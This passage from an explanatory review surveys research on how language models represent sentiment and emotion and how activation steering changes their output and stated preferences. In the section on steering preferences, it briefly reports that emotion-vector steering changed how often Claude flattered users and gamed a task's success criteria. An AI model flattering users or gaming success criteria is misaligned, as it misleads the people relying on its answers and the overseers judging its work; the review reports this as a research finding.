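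Two smaller tests used new material. The Llama direction correctly ordered 18 of 20 human-written pairs of formal and casual sentences, while random directions averaged about ten. Steering from specialist to child-friendly language beat a random direction in 19 of 20 comparisons, although five of the 20 steered texts had surface flaws.

The steering results show that tone can change largely independently of sentiment in Llama, but not that the model uses the patterns in the remainders. The steering directions came from the average effect of a tone across positive and negative texts, and that average cancels out when researchers subtract one set of texts from the other. To test the remainders, they would have to steer with the difference between positive and negative texts in each tone.

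### Valence and arousal

Psychologists have long described emotions with more than one number. In 1980, James Russell proposed a "circumplex" that arranges emotions in a circle along two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and corresponds to sentiment, while arousal runs from calm to excited. Anger has high arousal and sadness has low arousal, but both are unpleasant, so a sentiment direction alone would place them close together.

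Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal in three post-trained models, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for neutral comments, which gave 27 emotion vectors per layer. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1.

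Next, they applied PCA to the emotion vectors. Let Z contain each emotion's scores on the main PCA directions and y the valence ratings. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, finds the β that minimizes

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

The weights β combine the PCA directions into a valence axis. The same procedure gives an arousal axis, and the researchers adjusted the two to be perpendicular.

In Llama, the first PCA direction alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, so most of the valence result doesn't depend on combining directions. No single direction had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal. Combining directions by regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but these figures measure how well the axes fit the same 27 emotions used to construct them. An ordinary regression on ten directions would reach a correlation of around 0.6 even with 27 random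 numbers, so the arousal figure in particular needs to be checked on other data.

Sun and colleagues scored 44,728 English words on the valence and arousal axes and compared the scores with human ratings. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the axes account for about half of the variance in human valence ratings but only about 5% in arousal ratings. The researchers attribute the gap to context, because how exciting something is depends more on the situation than on a single word. Steering along the arousal axis also changed the intensity of the models' writing, so the axis captures something beyond the 27 labels.

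The evidence for a circle is weaker. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the emotions and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's emotions clearly form a ring by this measure.

Reichman and colleagues also found arousal harder to locate than valence in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first of the model's main directions of emotional variation resembled valence. They interpreted the second as a sense of control and the third as the tendency to approach or avoid something, and saw signs of arousal only in the fourth. These names are rough because they are based on the order of a few emotions along each direction.

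### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic. For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then across stories. They subtracted the average over all emotions, then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half of its variance. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

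Similar emotions had similar vectors. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, joy was grouped with excitement and sadness with grief. The first PCA direction explained 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second explained 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. These correlations use only the 45 emotions that had human ratings. The other 59% of the variance lies outside these two directions, so valence and arousal leave out most of the differences between emotions.

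Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, would produce a similar geometry from the stories or even just the emotion words. They also write that the representations "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions".

A different experiment gives better evidence that the vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. A user writes that they have taken some Tylenol, their pain is gone and they feel great, and asks for more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The score on the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference in early layers, but in later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model's reply. The user's words are equally cheerful in both versions, so the polarity of the wording can't explain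 the change.

The vectors also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to follow, rather than a lasting mood. The researchers trained another classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character was talking about something else. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion.

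### Opposite emotions with similar vectors

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports a different result in much smaller models. The main set ranged from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, with some comparisons at 7 and 8 billion. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions in two ways, once as the model wrote emotional stories and once as it read prepared passages.

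The emotions were distinguishable, but the vectors for opposite emotions didn't point in opposite directions. The lowest cosine similarity between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, and between "loving" and "hostile" it was 0.18. Jeong concluded that the method used on Claude fails to arrange emotions by valence in small models.

However, Jeong subtracted the activation for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, "happy" is at (3, 1) and "sad" is at (3, −1), where the first coordinate is emotional charge and the second is sentiment. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, because both words are much more emotional than neutral text. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), keeps the emotions in the same order but moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

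The negative values in Claude also follow partly from the procedure, because vectors that add up to zero must include some pairs with negative cosines. The informative part is which emotions form those pairs. Jeong points out that activations in many models lie within a narrow cone, which makes every cosine high. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.81, so 0.32 for "happy" and "sad" is low by comparison. Jeong allows that a weak valence order could exist within the cone.

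Later results suggest that it does. Hollowell found that the main direction of variation among emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.71 to 0.78 in all six versions of Gemma 2, the smallest of which has 2 billion parameters.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the Claude analysis in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, two post-trained models with public weights. They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions and tested both models on both sets. The table gives the highest correlation in any layer, so it shows the models at their best.

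| Model tested | Stories written by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence was easy to find with either set of stories. Finding arousal depended much more on who wrote the stories than on which model processed them. Some of the variation between studies may therefore come from the text used to find the directions.

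The replication also shows that a direction that works in one layer may work poorly in another. In Apertus, the direction of greatest variation had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the model, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, the correlation peaked before the middle and had fallen sharply by layer 18 of 42. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little around that point, so Gemma probably still represented valence, but along a different direction. When the researchers compared the valence directions of different Apertus layers, using that model's own stories, no cosine similarity exceeded 0.49 in absolute value.

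### A bent line

All these methods look for straight directions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked whether emotions lie along a curve instead. They had Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B identify the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions and kept the activations for correct answers. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them.

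A two-dimensional map of these distances resembled a V, with neutral text at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Human ratings often form a similar shape because intense feelings of either kind tend to have high arousal. The V also matches the charge and sentiment directions in the first equation above, with p and n as its arms. The maps matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

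When emotions are arranged in a V, the straight-line distance between two of them can be misleading. If grief is at (−2, 2), neutral text at (0, 0) and joy at (2, 2), the distance from grief to joy is 4 in a straight line but about 5.7 along the V, through neutral. Choi and Weber compared ordinary maps with Isomap, which measures distances along chains of neighbouring points and so can unroll a curve.

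When the map had only one dimension, Isomap raised a score for how well it preserved neighbours by 0.155 in Gemma and 0.099 in Mistral. With two to eight dimensions, the score changed by less than 0.03 either way. Choi and Weber suggest that Isomap had straightened the V. Straightening it would matter most if the V is narrow, because the single direction of greatest variation would then run upward and put joy next to grief. They conclude that the curvature is modest and that straight directions remain a good approximation if researchers use more than one.

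They also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, about 17 for Gemma's 20 emotions. The distance measure may contribute to this. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy in every layer, which makes most distances nearly equal. Placing 20 points equally far apart takes 19 dimensions. But the main findings also held with a distance based on cosine similarity, so they don't depend on the classifiers alone.

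The maps are also limited to comments whose emotion the models classified correctly, which were only 19.4% of comments for Gemma and 13.7% for Mistral.

### Splitting emotion into features

If the sentiment direction is a blend of narrower features, a sparse autoencoder might separate them. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

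h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is an offset. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 or 32,000 features per layer for the base models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 9,870 texts in which people had labelled their own emotions. They added "the emotion implied is:" after each text and examined the features active at the final token.

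Features for grammar and formatting appeared first, then features for topics and situations, and then features for emotions. The paper suggests that probes which detect emotion in the middle layers may be picking up situations associated with an emotion, such as a funeral. The prompt could also explain why the emotion features appeared late. The model is about to name an emotion at that token, so features that help it choose the word "fear" would be active near the end.

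Shu and colleagues tested which features mattered by setting them to zero one at a time and measuring the change in the logit for the correct emotion. Some features affected several emotions, while others were fairly specific. In Gemma-2-2B, anger and joy had more specific features than surprise and disgust. No influential feature was clearly about disgust, which the model seemed to predict through broader features for negative sentiment and emotional turmoil.

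That fits the smallest model's difficulty with disgust, on which it scored 0.28 out of 1. It fits Gemma-2-9B less well, which scored 0.60 on disgust and only 0.24 on surprise. The feature may also be missing because the autoencoder was too small. Shu and colleagues note that a larger one might find finer distinctions. The descriptions of features also come partly from other language models.

These results suggest that sentiment can be split into more specific parts, but they can't show whether the model has one axis for sentiment or separate positive and negative directions. Feature strengths in these autoencoders are never negative, so an autoencoder would need separate features for praise and complaint even if the language model stored them as positive and negative values of one number.

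### Base and post-trained models

Du, Sun, Sofroniew, van der Ben and their colleagues all studied post-trained models, so their results alone can't show what text prediction produces. Shu and colleagues used base models, and Choi and Weber reproduced their V-shaped map in a post-trained Llama with 70 billion parameters. The best evidence comes from comparing the base and post-trained versions of the same model.

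Hollowell made the cleanest comparison, using three sizes of Gemma 2. In an earlier paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Hollowell found that the 27-billion-parameter base model has the geometry reported for Claude. The table gives the share of the variation among emotion vectors that lies along the main direction.

| Gemma 2 size | Base | Post-trained |
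|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 31.6% | 31.9% |
| 9 billion | 29.8% | 29.2% |
| 27 billion | 26.7% | 27.3% |

After post-training, the correlation with valence rose slightly at every model size and the correlation with arousal fell slightly, but both changes were within the range that Hollowell attributed to noise. Model size had a larger effect, as the larger models spread emotional variation over more directions without weakening the link to valence.

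Other comparisons found larger changes, though not always in the same direction. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Post-training raised the score for emotions from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. All four scores are close to 0, so the emotions overlapped heavily in every case. The paper concludes that post-training reorganizes emotions that a model can already detect, but in Gemma this reorganization didn't separate them more clearly.

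Jeong's comparison suggests one reason for the disagreement. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote its own stories, the average cosine between emotion vectors fell from 0.633 in the base model to 0.441 in the post-trained one, so the emotions became easier to distinguish. When both versions read the same prepared passages, it fell only from 0.668 to 0.596. A base model is worse at following a request for a sad story, so its stories may contain less sadness. In Mistral 7B, post-training made almost no difference with either method.

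Reichman and colleagues found that post-training can improve one measure and worsen another. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training brought emotion directions from artificial examples closer to those from real English text, raising the average cosine from 0.84 to 0.93. But the distances between examples matched less well, and the error rose from 0.15 to 0.22. In OLMo 2, the same error fell from 0.59 to 0.32, while a separate measure showed severe distortion in nearly half of the layers.

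According to Hollowell's replication paper, Anthropic's researchers also applied the same emotion vectors to Claude and its base model. They found largely similar patterns of activation, with consistent shifts after post-training. This comparison shows how strongly each version responds along the same directions, but it can't show whether post-training added new ones.

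## How well does changing the representation control what a model writes?

A probe reads sentiment from a model's activations. Steering works the other way round: researchers change the activations while the model writes and check whether the text becomes more positive or more negative. The usual method adds a multiple of a direction d to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

α sets how far the activation moves along d, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. If an activation scores −2 on a sentiment direction d, adding 5d raises the score to 3 and leaves the components perpendicular to d unchanged.

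### Where to add the vector, and how much

The formula doesn't specify at which layers or tokens to add the vector. Some researchers add it in one layer and others in all of them. Some add it at only a few tokens of the prompt, while others add it at every token, including those the model writes.

Values of α from different papers are also hard to compare. An α of 10 might mean ten units of length, ten times the difference between two recorded activations, or ten times the length of a typical activation. It helps to calculate the size of the push relative to the activation, as Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did for experiments that switch a model's output from one language to another:

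ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

This ratio matters because each layer of a transformer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it, so adding a long vector shrinks the original activation. If d is perpendicular to h, the original activation keeps 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its length after the rescaling, which is 89% for ρ = 0.5, 71% for ρ = 1 and 10% for ρ = 10. That activation includes information about the topic and the grammar of the sentence so far, which the model needs to write fluently.

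A strong push can also distort the choice of words more directly. If the added vector stays in the stream until the last layer, it changes the logit of each word by roughly α(d · g), where g is the word's output vector. Odds grow exponentially with logits. Suppose that "the" has a probability of 0.5 at one point in a sentence and "love" has 0.001. Raising the logit of "love" by 2 still leaves "the" about 68 times as likely as "love". Raising it by 8 makes "love" about six times as likely as "the", even if the grammar requires "the".

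Adding a vector too strongly can ruin the text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL's activations at a strength of 100, and the model produced phrases such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". But the same model wrote coherent insults with an anger vector nearly ten times as long as the activations it changed. That vector changed the activations at only two tokens near the start of the prompt, so the model still had ordinary activations at the others.

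### From a fixed unit to a contrast vector

The 2017 experiment set the sentiment neuron to a constant instead of adding to its value. Fixing the score h · d at v is the same as adding (v − h · d)d to the activation h, so the size of the change depends on the text. An activation that already scores close to v hardly changes, while one with the opposite sentiment changes a lot. Adding αd shifts every activation by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them.

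In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a transformer's activations as it wrote. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a model produce a chosen sentence. Turner and colleagues designed "activation addition" to work without optimization, using just two short prompts.

For sentiment, the researchers ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through the model and recorded the activations entering one layer, padding the shorter prompt if the lengths differed. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations token by token, multiplied the difference by a strength c, and added it to the activations for the first few tokens of a new prompt at the same layer. The model then continued the new prompt as usual.

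GPT-2 XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. After Turner and colleagues added the love–hate vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They chose the most compelling of three completions for examples like this one. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the continuation hostile. Subtraction probably helps by cancelling what the two prompts have in common, such as being a single word at the start of a text. However, the choice of layer may also have contributed to the failure, because the failed example used layer 10 and the love vector worked best at layer 6.

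In a larger test, Turner and colleagues used 1,000 IMDB reviews and two models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B. They tried to make the model continue each review with the opposite sentiment, as judged by a separate classifier. They measured fluency by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable the continuation was to another language model. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 9 is like choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

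| Model | Intervention | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | none | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT | steering | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| OPT | prompting | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 | none | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 | steering | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Steering worked in both directions in both models, but only moderately. Without steering, more than 40% of the negative reviews already received a positive continuation, so the gains were 12 to 26 percentage points. (The paper's appendix gives OPT's gain toward positive text as 21 points, but the table implies 12.) Even in the best case, a third of the continuations kept the original sentiment. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, though some increase was inevitable because a review that suddenly reverses its opinion is hard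 to predict.

The comparison with other methods is less favourable than Turner and colleagues suggest. In their text, they mention only one method that was better at turning positive reviews negative, and its output was much less fluent. Their results include a second, FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier to guide word choice. It succeeded 53.2% of the time, and its perplexity of 25.1 was almost the same as steered OPT's. The comparison with prompting also looks unfair. The prompting figures seem to come from an earlier paper that sampled from the model's full range of words. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words, up to a total probability of 30%, which makes text more predictable.

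Sentiment steering works in OPT and GPT-2 XL, which are base models, so it doesn't require post-training. But a vector that works in one model may not work in another. The anger vector worked in GPT-2 XL but failed in a 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama.

A vector built from a single pair of prompts is noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) criticised activation addition for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts. It averaged the activation differences within hundreds of contrasting pairs, so that the quirks of individual prompts would tend to cancel, and added the result at every token after the prompt. Many later studies also build their vectors from averages.

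### Steering sentiment, valence and emotion

Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 small by adding increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction in the first layer. The prompt was an enthusiastic review that ended "I thought the movie was just very". GPT-4 labelled the continuations, which changed gradually from positive to negative. At a coefficient of −17, they were extremely negative but still partly coherent.

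The experiment used one prompt in one small model and didn't compare the direction with other vectors of the same length. Tigges and colleagues were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, but were partly reassured by the smoothness of the change and by their patching results. The patching results are stronger evidence, because a vector that only made negative words more likely would also produce a smooth change.

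Sun and colleagues ran a much broader test in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 130 emotionally neutral prompts, a mix of factual questions and story openings, so that any emotion in the replies was unlikely to come from the prompt. They steered in 12 directions, four along the valence and arousal axes and eight in between, at 45 strengths, adding the vector at every layer and token. A model trained on human ratings scored the replies for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 5. Without steering, replies averaged 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal. The table shows the changes at the greatest strength.

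| Direction of steering | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Toward pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Toward unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Toward excited | negligible | +0.50 |
| Toward calm | negligible | −0.16 |

Valence steering was almost symmetrical and covered about 37% of the scale. A second measure of sentiment, based on a list of positive and negative words, gave a similar result.

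Steering valence in either direction raised arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more exciting than neutral ones. The result also matches the V-shaped arrangement of emotions described in the previous section, in which both arms rise from a neutral point. But steering toward pleasant text raised arousal about as much as steering toward excitement did. The valence axis therefore also affects arousal, even though it is perpendicular to the arousal axis inside the model.

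Neither measure covers fluency, so the quality of the text could differ between the two directions even though the effect on valence is symmetric. Choi and Weber found such a difference when they steered a post-trained Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters between anger and joy. They took the weights of a classifier that separates the two emotions, scaled them to length one, and added the resulting vector with α = 1 in three of the model's 80 layers. The prompt was "Write one sentence."

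They also tested combining a push toward neutral with a push from neutral toward the target emotion. If emotions lie along a V, a straight push from one arm to the other might cross a region that ordinary text never reaches. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated 20 sentences from each condition for emotional tone and coherence, both from 1 to 10.

| Target and route | Tone | Coherence |
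|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

Steering toward joy left the sentences mostly fluent, while steering toward anger produced near-gibberish. With direct steering toward anger, only 46% of the words were recognizable English, and about 41% of those were swear words. Going through neutral raised the share of recognizable words to 53%, but raters didn't find the sentences more coherent.

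Choi and Weber suggest that anger steering may push activations into regions the model has never encountered, and that post-training may have weakened the model's representations of negative emotions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment has no unsteered sentences for comparison. If the model's ordinary sentences are already cheerful, joy steering may have required only a small change from its usual behaviour, while anger steering required a much larger one. The direct changes to the activations were equal in length, so length alone can't explain the difference between the joy and anger results.

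The asymmetry may not apply to other models or vectors. In Turner and colleagues' test, steering toward negative text harmed fluency slightly more in OPT, but steering toward positive text harmed it more in Llama 3.

Two studies described earlier got more consistent results. Du and colleagues steered tone, and *Do LLMs "Feel"?* steered emotions. However, both studies relied on other language models as judges.

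### Steering what a model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect choices as well as tone. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair, in both orders. They read each choice from the logits for "A" and "B" and converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

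Before steering, the researchers measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then added one emotion vector at a time, across several middle layers, to the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

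The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with the correlations measured beforehand. The researchers had chosen the 35 to include emotions associated with both high and low preference. This wide range tends to raise a correlation, so a random selection of emotions might give a lower one.

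These are stated preferences, since the model chose between descriptions of activities and didn't carry them out. The same paper reports that steering with emotion vectors also changed how often Claude behaved in misaligned ways, including flattering users and gaming a task's success criteria.

### Reliability and the comparison with prompting

Average effects can hide a lot of variation. If a vector raises a sentiment score by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30%, the average effect is still +1.1. Tan and colleagues (2024) found this kind of variation. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes their results, a vector that works on some inputs may have a weaker effect, no effect, or the opposite effect on others.

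Later studies have tried to predict when a vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined how well the differences between individual pairs of examples agree with their average. If Δ_i is the difference for pair i and v is the steering vector, the measure is

(1/n) Σ cos(Δ_i, v)

Vectors tended to work better when this agreement was higher. The study also linked reliability to how well the positive and negative activations separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) considers similar measures and others based on the shape of the two groups of activations.

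Du and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how sentiment would score on the agreement measure. The share of a typical difference that lay along their sentiment direction corresponds to a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.55, so individual examples agree only moderately with the shared direction. A sentiment vector could therefore work well on average but be unreliable for particular texts.

A separate question is whether steering controls a model better than simpler methods do. Braun and colleagues (2024) warned that existing tests covered only a few steering methods on a small scale. In response, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two post-trained Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the models answered ten ordinary instructions while the researchers tried to bring the concept into the answers. Another language model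 rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so the score penalizes a vector that makes the model repeat the concept and ignore the instruction. For steering methods, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and calculated the score on the other half.

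They also used AUROC to measure how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. AUROC is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows averages across models and layers.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
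| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly controlled the models best, and its lead was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model. A language model had written a prompt tailored to each concept, unlike in Turner and colleagues' comparison. With every steering method, steering more strongly made the answers less relevant to the instructions.

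The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. One possible reason is that the direction that best separates two groups of texts may not match the average difference between them. Suppose that texts with and without a concept differ by (2, 2) on average, but the second coordinate also varies widely for unrelated reasons. A good classifier then relies mostly on the first coordinate, so its direction is close to (1, 0). Steering along that direction mainly changes the first coordinate, while steering along the difference of means changes both, as happens in real text. The two methods may differ less in how well they steer sentiment, because they found almost the same sentiment direction in GPT-2 small.

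Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later found, in *Steering LLMs?*, that sparse autoencoder features scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark when the researchers used labelled examples to select and describe the features. A feature's poor performance may therefore result from a bad description rather than a bad direction.

The most comprehensive comparison still favours prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety, among other things. No activation steering method produced the target concept more strongly than the best form of prompting without causing more side effects overall. One of the strongest raised the concept rating in the larger model by 1.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, but lowered the model's other scores by an average of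 0.12 after normalization. With prompts in other languages, steering often still produced the concept, but relevance and fluency fell more.

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because researchers can adjust its strength continuously, which is difficult with a prompt. Both benchmarks took their concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues note that these descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Sentiment is broader and more common than most of these concepts, so steering may work better for sentiment than it does on average in the benchmarks.

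### Three explanations for a successful steer

Prompting's advantage matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it is little evidence of whether the model has a sentiment variable. Researchers can use steering to answer that question only if they know why it worked. If a model writes more cheerfully after steering, it may be using the direction as a measure of sentiment, so that later layers respond as they would to happier text. The steering vector may instead raise the probability of cheerful words directly, whatever the later layers do. Or steering may move activations outside their normal range and produce behaviour that no ordinary text would.

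Emotion vectors may work by directly promoting particular words. When Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied their vectors by the output vectors of words, the "desperate" vector favoured "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector favoured "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Sun and colleagues propose "lexical mediation" as one explanation for the effects of emotion steering on behaviour. On this account, the words that start different kinds of reply lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane, so steering changes which of them the model is likely to use. The stream of swear words in Choi and Weber's anger condition also looks more like the result of word promotion than like an angry person's writing.

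One control is to add the vector only to earlier tokens. A token's stream directly determines only the prediction made at that token, so the added vector can influence later words only through attention. Turner and colleagues changed only the start of the prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues, and Choi and Weber, added their vectors at every token. Attention heads could still copy the vector forward to later tokens. A stricter control would be to remove the parts of d that line up with the output vectors of emotional words and steer with what remains.

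Another control is to measure something other than emotional language, such as Claude's choices between "A" and "B". A vector that promotes words like "joy" would not obviously favour one letter. The researchers also added the vector to the descriptions of the activities, not to the token where the model gave its answer. Word promotion therefore can't easily explain the changes in preference. The vector may have changed how the model interpreted the descriptions, but that would still involve processing in later layers.

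A related worry is that a steering vector just acts like an extra word in the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this by taking the difference between the fixed input vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and adding it at layer 20. This had almost no effect, while the usual vector from layer 20 made the text angry. They concluded that most of the steering vector's effect comes from processing in the earlier layers. But activations in GPT-2 XL are much shorter at the start than at layer 20, so the vector made from the input vectors was also a smaller change. Scaling both vectors to the same length would have made the test fairer.

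Researchers can test whether a push works only because it is large by comparing it with random pushes of the same size. Srivastav did this for language in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. A push along the language direction raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random push produced only 2.7%. A push in the opposite direction lowered the share to 0.1%, while a random one left it at 86.6%.

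Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison for anger. At a strength of 1, random vectors changed the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, but did not visibly change the text. At a strength of 10, the random vectors changed the text noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. The angry tone therefore came from the direction of the anger vector, not just its size.

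Outperforming a random direction is a fairly weak test of a steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses, and also to any dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described. A random control can therefore rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect, but it can't show that the steering vector avoids such a pathway. Yang and colleagues include a somewhat stricter control, a vector built in the usual way after shuffling the labels. A vector for a different emotion would be stricter still. The most direct check is to keep the steered scores within the range that real texts produce, as directional patching does by taking each score from another text.

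Steering can show that changing a model's score along a direction is enough to change the text, but not that the model relies on that score when nobody interferes. The patching and ablation results for sentiment address this, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. For emotions in Claude, the best evidence is the correlation of 0.85, which shows that the vectors' activity on ordinary descriptions predicted the effect of adding them. Steering that only disrupted the model or directly promoted certain words would not easily produce that match. But many of the 35 vectors differ mainly in valence, so the correlation may largely reflect one variable tested many times.
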